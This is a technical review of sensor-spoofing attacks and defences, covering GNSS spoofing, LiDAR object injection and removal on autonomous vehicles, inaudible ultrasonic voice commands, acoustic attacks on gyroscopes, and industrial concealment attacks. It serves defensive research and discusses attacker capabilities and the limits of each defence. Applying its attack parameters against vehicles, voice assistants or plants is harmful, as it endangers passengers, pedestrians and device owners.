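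Many methods of this kind check whether signals from several satellites arrive from the same direction, so they fail against an attacker who uses a separate antenna for each signal. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (Elmiger, Marti and Studer, 2025) proposes a method called SCHIEBER that doesn't assume the spoofed signals share a direction. It also handles jammers, which mask the satellite signals with noise. It needs an almanac and the approximate time, but not even a rough estimate of the receiver's position.

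SCHIEBER first combines the antennas' signals to cancel strong interference from particular directions. It then searches for each satellite's code and keeps every match, because the strongest match may be the false one. Two matches for the same satellite are a clear sign of spoofing but don't show which is genuine.

SCHIEBER checks whether satellite signals are genuine by testing them in pairs. The receiver and two satellites form a triangle. The almanac gives the distance between the satellites. The pseudoranges give the other two sides, apart from the clock error, and the antenna array gives the angle between those two sides. If both signals are genuine, the three sides and the angle must be consistent with each other.

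For example, two satellites at distances of 21,000 and 23,000 km, in directions at right angles to each other, are about 31,100 km apart. If one antenna imitates both, the angle between the signals is zero, and the same distances would put the satellites only 2,000 km apart. This contradicts the almanac, so at least one of the signals must be false.

SCHIEBER uses these comparisons to identify the genuine signals and calculates the position from them. In case a false signal gets through, the calculation gives less weight to pseudoranges that are inconsistent with the rest.

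Elmiger and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one example, the receiver had eight antennas and the jammer was 30 dB stronger than the satellite's signal. Ordinary processing lost the satellite, but the new filter recovered it. The filter did not remove a spoofer as strong as the satellite. The spoofer produced a second, equally high match, so the defence against spoofing depends on the triangle test.

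The simulations also assume a direct path to every visible satellite, with negligible reflections. On a city street, reflections could lead SCHIEBER to discard genuine signals, because it rejects any that don't seem to come from a single direction. The attack model excludes spoofers that cancel the genuine signal at the receiver, because Elmiger and colleagues consider such cancellation hardly feasible against several antennas.

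The triangle test also restricts the directions of the attacker's antennas much more than the size of the error the attacker can cause. If a false position is 10 km from the true one, the direction to a satellite 20,000 km away changes by less than 0.03 degrees, which is too little for a small array to detect. An attacker with a transmitter in the true direction of each satellite could therefore still pass the test. A well-spread formation of separate receivers imposes the same demanding requirement.

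### Recovering the true position

A formation check shows the operator that the reported positions are false, but not where the vehicle is. A ship's crew can switch to other instruments, but a drone in flight may have no alternative. To recover the true position, the receiver has to find the genuine signals among the false ones and use only those.

*Results on GNSS Spoofing Mitigation Using Multiple Receivers* (2022) describes a way to do this with separate receivers. Each receiver follows both the genuine and the false version of every satellite's signal, which takes twice as many channels as normal. For satellites $k$ and $l$ and receivers 1 and 2, the system computes the double difference

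$$(R_{k1} - R_{k2}) - (R_{l1} - R_{l2}).$$

If both signals come from one antenna, each bracket contains the same difference in path length and the same clock errors, so the double difference is zero apart from noise. If at least one signal is genuine, the double difference is generally not zero and changes as the satellite moves. The algorithm fits a straight line to the double difference over time and tests whether the line's offset and slope could both be zero. The designer sets the test's threshold according to the share of spoofed pairs that the test may miss.

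A single test can be wrong, so the algorithm counts how often each signal appears in a pair that looks spoofed. It discards any signal with a count of three or more, on the assumption that the attacker's antenna imitates at least four satellites. An attacker who used a separate antenna for each satellite would break this assumption, and the algorithm could accept the false signals.

In tests with a signal simulator, the method worked when the receivers were at least 5 metres apart. At 20 metres, it correctly authenticated six of seven pseudoranges within 30 seconds. With phase measurements, the receivers could be closer together, but their clocks had to be synchronised more precisely. The method also worked in tests where the attacker rebroadcast live satellite signals. Like SCHIEBER, it assumes there are no reflections.

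The attacker can prevent recovery by transmitting at high power. If the false signals are only slightly stronger than the satellites' signals, the receivers may still be able to track the genuine ones, but much stronger false signals can make the genuine ones impossible to track. The receivers can then still identify the false signals, and the extra power may itself reveal the attack, but they have no genuine signals from which to calculate a position.

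## Overlapping sensors on vehicles

Self-driving cars often carry several sensors that cover the same stretch of road. If an attacker misleads one, the others may still show what is really there, but the car benefits only if its software combines the readings correctly. Most of the research is about LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

### How false returns add or hide objects

A LiDAR sends out a short infrared pulse and times the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time $t$, the object is at distance

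$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, so a reflection after 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. A spinning LiDAR does this in many directions and produces a point cloud, a 3D map in which each point marks a surface that reflected a pulse. The Velodyne VLP-16, which most of the experiments below used or simulated, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and takes a measurement every 0.2° as it turns, or 80 points per degree. A detector, usually a neural network, then draws a box around each car or pedestrian in the cloud.

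A spoofer picks up the LiDAR's pulses with a light sensor and sends back its own pulses. The LiDAR can't distinguish these from reflections, so it records points at distances that depend on when the false pulses arrive. Enough false points in the right places can make the detector report a car on an empty road.

An attacker can hide an object because LiDARs usually keep only the strongest return in each direction, so a strong false pulse replaces the genuine point. The Object Removal Attack (ORA; Hau et al., 2021) moves some of an object's points further away until the detector no longer recognises the shape. The Physical Removal Attack (PRA), from *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju et al., 2023), instead moves the points very close to the LiDAR. Sensors and driving software discard such points because they usually come from the car itself or from stray reflections, so the object's points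 disappear without replacement. For a VLP-16 running with Baidu's Apollo software, the filter for close points removes everything within 90 cm.

A cruder method is to fire pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, without matching its timing. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), this turns the point cloud into almost random noise.

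### What limits the attacker

The attacker needs a line of sight to the LiDAR and has to keep a narrow beam on it as the car moves. Cao and colleagues tested their attack at up to 10 metres. Against a car moving at about 5 km/h, it removed at least 90% of a traffic cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%. Two years later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on vehicles moving at 60 km/h. But *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it takes precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor.

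An attacker must time false pulses precisely because the VLP-16 accepts returns for only about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, which corresponds to a range of 100 metres. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. Newer LiDARs also randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that these features make it harder to inject a chosen shape. However, Sato and colleagues designed an attack that removes real points and works against LiDARs with fingerprinting if the attacker partly knows the scan timing.

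The attack is also limited in width, because a LiDAR's optics accept light only from roughly the direction the sensor is facing. A spoofer can therefore change only the points in directions near its own. The spoofer in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) covered 8°. Sun, Cao and colleagues reached 10° and 200 points in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), and by 2023 Cao and colleagues could stably remove every point across about 45°, or roughly 3,600 points.

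To hide an object of width $w$ at distance $d$, the attacker needs an angle $\theta$ with

$$w = 2d\sin(\theta/2).$$

With an angle of 10°, attackers can hide the back of a car 1.8 metres wide only while it is more than about 10 metres away, but with 45° they can hide it down to about 2.4 metres. The limits on angle, range and number of points have all loosened within a few years as equipment improved, so a defence that relies on them may not last, and is less dependable than one that relies on the attacker's need for a line of sight.

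### Tests with one, two and three LiDARs

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) credits the idea of overlapping sensors to Shin and co-authors, who suggested it in 2017 along with randomised pulses, but adds that their proposals don't meet all of the survey's criteria for a good defence. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the overlap helps. It noted that earlier studies had tested ORA and PRA only on single LiDARs, although many self-driving cars have several.

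They simulated 3,115 scenes in a digital copy of Tokyo's Shinjuku district, with cars and pedestrians on all sides of the vehicle, and compared three layouts:

- one LiDAR in the centre of the roof
- two LiDARs stacked at the centre, about 70 mm apart
- three LiDARs in a row, with one at the centre and one 0.554 metres to either side

The researchers recorded the point clouds and then applied the attacks in software, always to the central LiDAR. For ORA they moved up to 400 points of each object one to three metres further away. For PRA they deleted every point within an angle of up to 40° around the object, about 3,100 points on average. The driving software, Autoware, pooled the clouds from all the LiDARs and passed them to the CenterPoint detector, which the researchers hadn't tuned for the simulation.

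The attack success rate is the share of the objects found without the attack that the detector misses under it. At the strongest settings, it fell by roughly these amounts compared with a single LiDAR:

| Attack | Hidden object | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORA, 400 points | Vehicle | 75% | 83% |
| PRA, 40° | Vehicle | 65% | 83% |
| ORA, 400 points | Pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
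| PRA, 40° | Pedestrian | 55% | 75% |

These reductions are relative, so if an attack hid 90% of vehicles from one LiDAR, an 83% reduction would still leave about 15% hidden.

Some of PRA's remaining success against two LiDARs may come from vehicles that the detector can find only with points from both. When PRA deletes such a vehicle's points from the central LiDAR, the detector has only the other LiDAR's points, about as many as a single LiDAR would provide without an attack, and misses the vehicle.

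Lee and colleagues also measured recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds. Under ORA with 400 points, recall for vehicles fell to about 30% with one LiDAR but stayed above 99% with two or three. This is hard to reconcile with the attack success rates. Recall above 99% means the attack hid at most about 1% of vehicles. If that was a 75% reduction, the attack hid only about 4% from a single LiDAR, which doesn't fit a recall of 30%. Lee and colleagues may have counted matches differently for the two measures. Both show a large benefit for vehicles, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

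The pedestrian results are much weaker evidence, and the 100% reduction shows very little about how well a working pedestrian detector would resist the attack. With one LiDAR and no attack, the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians, and it was unsure even about those. The attack success rate counts only the pedestrians it found. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor detection to a mismatch between the detector's training data and the simulated pedestrians. They had relaxed the required overlap between the detected and true boxes from 0.5 to 0.2 to allow for this mismatch.

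The experiment also assumed that an attack on the central LiDAR doesn't affect the others. This is least certain for the stacked pair. From 50 metres away, two sensors 70 mm apart are separated by only 0.08°, so a slightly spread beam could reach both. Pulses timed for one sensor would probably miss the other's receiving windows, but fast untimed pulses could disturb both. The outer sensors in the three-LiDAR layout are 1.1 metres apart. A beam wide enough to reach both would cover about 250 times the area of one 70 mm wide, so the attacker would need a far more powerful laser. The simulation didn't model the beam, so it couldn't show this advantage.

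Lee and colleagues chose the layouts to provide different amounts of redundancy, not because they were optimal or common. The layouts with two and three LiDARs differ in both the number of sensors and their positions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The study is reasonable evidence that a second unattacked LiDAR helps against hiding, but gives little guidance on where to put that LiDAR.

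### Pooling points or requiring agreement

Pooling helps against hiding attacks because the detector can find an object from any LiDAR's points. For the same reason, it also lets false points from one LiDAR into the shared cloud. Lee and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, so their results don't measure this weakness.

Suppose that two LiDARs cover the same road, each with its own detector, and the attacker controls only LiDAR 1. The software can accept an object if either LiDAR detects it, which is roughly what pooling does, or only if both do:

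| Attack on LiDAR 1 | Accept if either detects it | Accept only if both detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real pedestrian | The car detects the pedestrian | The car misses the pedestrian |
| Adds a false car | The car brakes for nothing | The car ignores the false object |

A designer might accept any object that either LiDAR detects, because hiding a real object can cause a collision. But false objects are also dangerous. Sun and colleagues point out that a phantom car can make a fast vehicle brake hard enough to injure its passengers, or hold up traffic by keeping a vehicle stopped at a green light.

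The software could also raise an alarm when the two clouds disagree but, as with the two thermometers, it can't always determine which is false. If LiDAR 2 shows a car and LiDAR 1 shows the open road behind that spot, an attacker may have used ORA on LiDAR 1 or added a false car to LiDAR 2, and the readings can be the same in both cases. PRA is easier to identify because it leaves LiDAR 1 with no points in that direction. The software can treat the gap as missing data instead of an empty road, and rely on LiDAR 2.

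With more LiDARs, the software can take a vote. If $N$ LiDARs cover an object, the attacker controls $k$ of them and the software requires $m$ detections, the attacker can't add an object when $k < m$ and can't hide one when $N - k \ge m$. Both conditions can hold only if

$$N \ge 2k + 1,$$

the same number of sensors that an operator needs to recover the state of a dynamic system. Three LiDARs and a two-vote rule therefore withstand either attack on any one of them.

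The vote assumes that every unattacked LiDAR detects the object, but a LiDAR can miss objects that are distant or partly hidden. If each of three LiDARs independently detects a pedestrian 90% of the time, at least two do so 97.2% of the time without an attack. If an attacker blinds one, both of the others must detect the pedestrian, which happens 81% of the time. Accepting a detection from either one would raise the rate to 99%.

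### Cameras that only confirm what LiDAR finds

Adding a camera may not solve the problem. A laser attack on the LiDAR doesn't erase a pedestrian from the camera image, but many systems in effect require both sensors to detect the pedestrian.

Cao and colleagues simulated PRA on recorded scenes with 200 cars and pedestrians that a LiDAR detector had recognised easily, and tested three systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. Removing all of a vehicle's LiDAR points cut detection from 72% to 6% in Frustum-ConvNet, from 82% to 8% in AVOD and from 44% to zero in Autoware's system. The attack left the camera images unchanged, and Cao and colleagues suggest that these systems rely mostly on LiDAR to find obstacles.

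A missed detection in one frame doesn't necessarily cause a crash, so researchers also need to test the whole driving system. *Poster* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) ran the newer Autoware Universe software in a simulator and erased a parked car's LiDAR points, using removal probabilities from physical attacks on moving vehicles. The simulated vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs with LiDAR alone, and in all five with each of two systems that also used a camera.

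The camera didn't help because the software used the LiDAR data first. It grouped LiDAR points into clusters, then projected each cluster onto the camera image and kept it if it overlapped enough with an object there. Without LiDAR points there was no cluster to check, so the software couldn't use even a correct camera detection. The other detectors in the test also needed LiDAR points.

This test is small and preliminary. A system that crashed 55% of the time would still crash in all five runs about one time in twenty, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit from the camera. The explanation based on the software's structure is stronger evidence than the crash count, but it applies only to systems built this way. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how sensor attacks affect complete driving systems, likewise links LiDAR removal to collisions when LiDAR dominates the combination of sensors.

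The attacker may not need to hide the obstacle for the whole approach. In another simulation, Cao and colleagues removed a sector only 5° wide, and the car could crash even when the obstacle was in that sector for 40% of the drive. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. At 32 km/h, the top speed in that simulation, and with braking of 6 m/s², this is about 6.6 metres. If the obstacle reappears closer than that, the car can't stop in time.

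A safer design would let the camera report an obstacle by itself, at least to make the car slow down. The car might then brake for a picture of a person on a billboard. Stereo cameras could reduce such errors because they estimate distance by comparing two views. Lee and colleagues describe work by Liu and Park that checks LiDAR detections against a stereo camera and vice versa. (A later section covers attacks that make camera and LiDAR agree on a false scene.)

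### Checking whether the lasers could have passed through

Even a single LiDAR can expose some false objects, because its pulses can't pass through a solid car. Sun and colleagues used this fact after noticing that attackers could make a detector report a car by adding only 60 false points, although a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000.

Researchers suspected that detectors had learned to accept cars with few points because distant cars, and cars partly hidden behind others, return few points. To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from real recordings and moved them to just in front of the vehicle, where neither distance nor an obstruction could explain the missing points. All three detectors tested still found every car, nearly always with about the same confidence as before. An attacker using more than 60 points in such patterns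 succeeded over 80% of the time against all three.

Training the detectors on examples of the attack helped little. The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% for another, and both detectors became more than 10% worse at finding the real cars that are hardest to detect.

Sun and colleagues then built CARLO, which checks each detected car in two ways. One check divides the box around the car into 25 cm cells and calculates

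$$f = \frac{\text{cells that laser pulses passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}}.$$

A real car blocks the pulses at its surface, so $f$ should be low. This takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for every detection. The faster check takes all the points in the directions covered by the box and calculates the share that lie behind it:

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in those directions}}.$$

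Suppose the box covers 2,000 laser directions, and a false car accounts for 60 of them. If the other 1,940 pulses reflect off something behind the box, $g$ is 97%. CARLO uses $g$ to decide the clear cases and calculates $f$ only for the rest, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

CARLO reduced the average attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it flagged as false were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. It also withstood an adaptive attacker who tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, with less empty space inside. That attacker could only move and rotate the false points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box, so this wasn't a very demanding test. Sun and colleagues also built the geometry into the detector itself by giving it a view of the scene from the LiDAR's position, which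 reduced the average success rate to about 2.3%.

All these results assume an attacker with at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues accept that these checks could not distinguish a false car with around 1,500 well-placed points from a real one. With the 2,000 directions above, that many points would reduce $g$ to 25%. Later spoofers exceeded 1,500 points. Cao and colleagues could control about 3,600, and *Navigating Threats* describes an attack that injected thousands of points with the right shape and position. The physics behind CARLO's checks still holds, but the checks no longer rule out the best-equipped attackers.

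CARLO also makes real objects slightly easier to hide. As PRA removes a real car's points, the car begins to look like a sparse false one, and CARLO rejects it. Cao and colleagues found that an attacker needed to remove points across 7.98° on average to hide a vehicle from a detector with CARLO, compared with 8.77° without it. For pedestrians, the angle fell from 3.34° to 2.7°. A stricter test for false objects therefore makes real ones easier to hide, as does requiring two LiDARs to agree.

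Attacks that remove LiDAR points need a separate check. Cao and colleagues proposed raising an alarm when the point cloud is empty across more than 1° of the horizontal view. This caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded from a real LiDAR, with false alarms on 0.02% of about 7,480 normal scenes. It doesn't detect ORA, which moves points without leaving a gap. An attacker who knows about the check could presumably avoid the alarm by leaving a few scattered points in the emptied sector.

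### Sensors with different viewpoints

Software that keeps each LiDAR's point cloud separate can apply the same reasoning between sensors. If LiDAR 1 shows a solid car where pulses from LiDAR 2 passed freely, one of the clouds must be false. The software cannot make this comparison if it pools the points without recording which sensor each came from.

The distance between the sensors matters, much as it does for satellite-navigation receivers. Suppose two LiDARs spin in step and a distant attacker's pulses reach both at nearly the same time. Each LiDAR then places the false car in the same position relative to itself, so the two copies are as far apart as the sensors. A gap of 554 mm would be easy to see in the point clouds, but a gap of 70 mm could pass for measurement error.

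To make the copies coincide, the attacker has to follow each LiDAR's scan and send it separately timed pulses. If the false car is 10 metres straight ahead of one LiDAR, it must appear 3.2° to the side for a second LiDAR 0.554 metres from the first, which is 16 measurement steps on a VLP-16. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about hiding an object, which would require a spoofer for every LiDAR that can detect it.

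Placing sensors on different sides of the car also makes attacks harder, because the bodywork can block the attacker's view of some of them. But it reduces the overlap between the sensors' views of the road. Lee and colleagues describe a typical arrangement with one LiDAR on the roof and others covering the front, sides and rear. A pedestrian directly ahead may be visible only to the roof and front sensors, and an attacker standing near the pedestrian probably has a line of sight to both. The sensors on the back and sides don't help in that case, however many there are.

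## Using attenuation and shielding between attacker and sensor

An attacker's signal changes on its way to the sensor. Sound, for example, spreads out, loses energy to the air and has to get around or through the device's casing. If the attacker's signal changes differently from a genuine one, a device with several sensors can measure the difference, and a designer can increase that difference by adding a barrier.

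Most of the research concerns phones and smart speakers that respond to voice commands. Many of these devices can open a door or control other equipment, so a false command can have physical consequences.

### Commands that people cannot hear

An attacker can send a voice command on ultrasound, at frequencies too high for people to hear. A perfect microphone would record only ultrasound, which the device would filter out. But the output of a real microphone also contains a small term proportional to the square of its input. If $v(t)$ is the command and $f_c$ the ultrasonic frequency that carries it, microphone $i$ receives

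$$x_i(t) = A_i\,[1 + v(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

After squaring and filtering, what remains is proportional to

$$A_i^2\,[1 + 2v(t) + v(t)^2].$$

This contains the original command, and the device responds as if someone had spoken it. Because the amplitude $A_i$ is squared, a microphone that receives the ultrasound at half the amplitude records the command at a quarter of the strength. Relative differences in signal strength between microphones are therefore larger in the recordings than in the air.

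Distance used to limit these attacks more than it does now. When Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) began their work, attackers had to be within 5 feet (1.5 metres) of an Amazon Echo, because ultrasound loud enough to work from farther away became audible. They extended the range to 25 feet (7.6 metres). Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, cite a later system that reached 19.8 metres with 40 speakers and an external power supply. Their own device fits in a bag and had an average success rate of 76% at 8.85 metres.

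### Measuring the device's acoustic shadow

Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *EarArray* (2021), detect inaudible commands by comparing the strength of the recorded command at several microphones. Air absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound. Over a distance $\Delta d$, the amplitude falls according to

$$E(d + \Delta d) = E(d)\,e^{-a(\omega)\Delta d}, \qquad a(\omega) = a_0\,\omega^n,$$

where $\omega$ is the angular frequency and $n$ is between 0 and 2. The paper's abstract emphasises this effect, but it is tiny across a smart speaker. At 25 kHz, air absorbs roughly 1 dB per metre, which reduces the amplitude by only about 1% over 10 cm.

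The body of the device has a much larger effect. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 cm and bends easily around a speaker 10 cm wide. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so the speaker casts an acoustic shadow. In the paper's simulations, almost no ultrasound reached the far side of a cylinder, while the audible sound was nearly uniform around it.

Outside researchers can't get separate recordings from each microphone in a commercial device, so Zhang and colleagues built two prototypes. The first was a cylinder 15 cm high and 10 cm wide, with one microphone in the centre of the top and four evenly spaced around the side, each about 7 cm from the next. The second was the size of a phone, with microphones on the top, back and bottom.

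The software calculates the range and standard deviation of the microphones' signal power, and the correlation between the spectra of the two microphones whose power differs most. A simple classifier uses these three numbers to decide whether a command is genuine. With the cylinder, it was right about 99% of the time. Accuracy changed little with distance, from 30 cm to 3 metres, or with the direction of the source. The more difficult tests gave these results:

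| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three microphones on the phone-sized prototype | Above 96.8% |
| Cylinder, with an obstacle in front of the attacker's speaker | At least 97.7% |
| Cylinder, near two walls | At least 97.8% |
| Cylinder, with two ultrasound sources at equal distances | 91.1% |

The second source partly fills in the shadow, and the system then detected only 85.7% of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have about a 54% chance of getting at least one command through, though the failed attempts could alert the owner. Detection fell this low only when both sources were 60 cm from the device, so an attacker has to place two speakers carefully. The test didn't include attackers with more than two speakers.

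The 99% figure may not apply to ordinary smart speakers. All five models that Zhang and colleagues list have their microphones on a flat top, where the body would not shield any of them from ultrasound coming from the side. A manufacturer could move some microphones to the sides. Phones already have microphones facing different ways, but with only three, accuracy was lowest when sound from the source's direction reached them almost equally.

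Even a small error rate can be a nuisance. If a household gives 50 commands a day and the detector rejects 1% of genuine ones, someone has to repeat a command every other day.

### Telling live speech from a recording

EarArray isn't designed to detect a recording of the owner's voice played through an ordinary loudspeaker, because the recording is audible sound and bends around the device as speech does. Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, developed a system called ArrayID for this attack. Its main measurement, the array fingerprint, is the standard deviation across microphones of the logarithm of the sound's amplitude at each frequency:

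$$A_F = \operatorname{std}\big(\log[y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_N]\big).$$

In their model, amplitude falls exponentially with distance, so the fingerprint is proportional to the standard deviation of the distances from the source to the microphones. When the source moves, it gets closer to some microphones in a circular array and further from others, so the standard deviation stays almost constant. In a simulation with a 5 cm radius, it varied by less than 0.001 cm with six microphones, but between 0 and 7.07 cm with two.

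The model explains why the fingerprint is stable, but not why it differs between a person and a loudspeaker, because absorption in air depends on a sound's frequency, not on what produced it. Meng and colleagues later explain the difference more plausibly by noting that neither a mouth nor a loudspeaker is a single point, so each produces a different pattern of sound across the array. The case for ArrayID therefore depends mainly on experiments.

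The researchers collected 32,780 recordings of 20 people and of 14 devices replaying their voices. ArrayID combines the fingerprint with other features of the sound in a small neural network. It classified 99.84% of the recordings correctly, accepting 13 of 22,539 replays and rejecting 40 of 10,241 genuine commands. Accuracy varied little with the number of microphones, from 99.78% with four to 99.82% with six and 99.90% with eight. It stayed above 99.4% when the researchers trained the system at one distance and tested it at others.

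Those results come from people whose voices were also in the training data. For new speakers, average accuracy fell to 92.97%, and for one person it was 74.53%. Background noise of 65 dB reduced accuracy to 86.3%. A new user can improve accuracy by recording some commands, but visitors and noisy kitchens remain a problem.

*Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses a microphone array and a deep learning model to detect replays, inaudible commands and several other attacks. The detector's equal error rate (its error rate when set to accept attacks and reject genuine speech equally often) was 6.6%, rising to 8.8% in new rooms. ArrayID's was 0.17% on its own recordings, but the two tests used different data and attacks, so they don't show which detector is better.

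### A filter in front of the microphone

A barrier can weaken an ultrasonic attack before it reaches the microphone. An electronic filter after the microphone's amplifier comes too late, because distortion has already turned the ultrasound into an audible command. A filter before the amplifier could work, but manufacturers usually seal the microphone and amplifier in one chip.

Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, describe a 3D-printed resin attachment that fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. It contains small cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency,

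$$f_0 = \frac{c}{4(h+r)},$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, $h$ the depth of the cavity and $r$ the radius of its neck. To absorb sound at 25 kHz, the depth and radius must add up to about 3.4 mm.

One cavity normally covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. Ning, Wang and Tang placed three cavities of different depths in a line, 0.1 mm apart. At that spacing the cavities affect their neighbours, which makes each cavity's band nearly four times as wide. In simulation, the three together let through less than 15% of the ultrasound across the whole range, and measurements with an ultrasonic microphone agreed well with the simulation.

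MetaGuardian has a separate defence against adversarial audio, which contains small changes designed to make a speech recogniser detect a command that people don't notice. These changes are often between 2 and 4 kHz. Removing that band would also damage genuine speech, so a coiled channel amplifies it instead, by up to 37.6 times in simulation. This distorts the attack but affects speech less, because most of the information in speech is at lower frequencies. The resin also blocks light, to stop attackers from sending commands by shining a laser at the microphone.

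The researchers counted how many of 30 attempts with each attack failed:

| Attack | Closest test | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three inaudible attacks, at 18, 25 and 40 kHz | 0.5 metres | More than 93% |
| Five kinds of adversarial audio | 0.1 metres | More than 97% |

Every attempt failed at the longer distances that earlier studies had reported for these attacks. Some of these failures may be due to a weaker transmitter, because the inaudible attacks in this test used a 3-watt speaker, while the system that originally reached 19.8 metres used 40 speakers. For the laser attack, the researchers shone a 60 mW laser pointer at the resin from five angles and measured no light passing through.

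With the attachment fitted, nine phones and smart speakers recognised every genuine command in the test, whether from 20 volunteers or a speech synthesiser. Short commands such as "Play music" are fairly easy to recognise, so the attachment could still impair long dictation or call quality. It also blocks ultrasound that some devices use to detect gestures or nearby objects. The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 mm, and a smart speaker needs one attachment for each microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang accept that such designs can be bulky and unattractive.

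### Sound that imitates motion

Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration. The small versions in phones, drones and headsets contain a tiny mass that moves when the device does, but sound near its resonant frequency can also move it. *Siren Song* (2025), which studies attacks on virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, models the measured acceleration as

$$\hat s(t) = s(t) + A_0 A_1\cos(2\pi F_a t + \phi),$$

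where $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, $A_1$, $F_a$ and $\phi$ are the amplitude, frequency and phase of the acoustic interference, and $A_0$ is the attenuation between the source and the sensor. An enclosure works by reducing $A_0$.

A sensor's electronics can turn a rapid vibration around zero into a false movement instead of averaging it out. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second without filtering the signal first, a 5,001 Hz vibration looks like a slow movement at 1 Hz. An overloaded amplifier can also cut off one side of the vibration more than the other, which creates a steady false reading. Software that receives only the digital readings can't reliably distinguish either error from real motion, so the vibration has to be filtered out before it overloads the amplifier or is sampled.

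*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb the gyroscope in a camera gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a camera steady. The attack can make the tracking software follow a different object. The paper suggests enclosing the gyroscope in acoustic foam, metallic fabric or a metamaterial (a structure whose geometry blocks chosen frequencies). This would add weight and cost, and strong sounds might still get through. An earlier paper, *A Filtering Algorithm of MEMS Gyroscope to Resist Acoustic Interference*, also notes that absorbing coatings and damping shells make the sensor bulkier and usually protect against only part of the frequency range.

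A designer can also change the sensor itself. In simulations reported in *Theoretical and Experimental Study on Nonlinear Failure of an MEMS Accelerometer*, stronger damping of the moving mass almost eliminated the response to sound near the resonant frequency, and a low-pass filter removed the rest. The paper leaves experimental testing to future work.

Software can also check the gimbal's gyroscope against the camera's rotation, estimated from successive images. The two measurements normally agree but diverge under attack. *Banshee* found that limiting the gimbal's speed after detecting a divergence made attacks less successful.

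### More power and other routes

An attacker can try to overcome a barrier by using more power or moving closer. If MetaGuardian lets through 15% of the ultrasound's amplitude, the attacker needs about 6.7 times the original amplitude, or 44 times the power, to produce the same signal at the microphone. Reducing the distance by a factor of 6.7 has roughly the same effect. Both make the attacker easier to notice. *SoK* points out that high-power ultrasound can produce audible sound in the speaker and the air.

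An attacker may find it easier to change frequency. MetaGuardian's filters cover fixed bands, and Ning, Wang and Tang say the system is ineffective against attacks that switch frequencies. They suggest using adjustable materials, but these would need electrical control, so the attachment would no longer be passive.

Other attacks don't rely on sound travelling through the air from the attacker. *SUAD* (2025) describes ultrasound that reaches a voice assistant through a solid surface, such as the table it stands on. EarArray, which measures the arrangement of shadows, and MetaGuardian, which uses cavities, are both designed for sound that arrives through the air. Electromagnetic interference can inject a command without any sound, and MetaGuardian doesn't protect against it. *SoK* also suggests that attackers could use a device's own components against its sensors, in which case distance from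 the attacker would no longer help.

A barrier is least useful when the attack uses frequencies that the sensor needs. MetaGuardian has open channels so that the owner's voice can reach the microphone, and a recording of that voice played at normal volume could pass through them too. The device would then have to detect the recording with a system such as ArrayID, or ask for a PIN before unlocking a door.

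## How industrial processes limit hidden manipulation

Barriers and wider spacing don't help when an attacker changes readings on a plant's network. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that new security features have to work with decades-old devices that can't authenticate or encrypt their messages. But the industrial process limits how fast a false reading can do damage and how long the attacker can hide it.

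A tank takes time to fill and a reactor takes time to heat up, which delays the damage from an attack. Conservation laws also link the sensor readings. Water that enters a tank must stay there or leave, so the level and flow readings have to agree. Equipment has hard limits too, so a pump can't deliver more than its capacity, whatever command it receives.

How long inertia delays an attack depends partly on the attacker's skill. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, simulated attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a model chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. The attacker blocked new messages, so the controller kept using the last reading it had received. When the attacker froze one vessel's level reading while the plant ran steadily, forcing a shutdown took 12.03 hours. It took only 3.43 hours when the attacker first froze the reading of the flow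 out of that vessel, which made the level swing, and then froze the level reading at its lowest point.

As with satellite navigation, signatures don't stop an attacker who only delays messages. The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing how quickly each part of the plant responds. They may have to disturb the process to find out, and Krotofil notes that a detector monitoring the process could register these tests.

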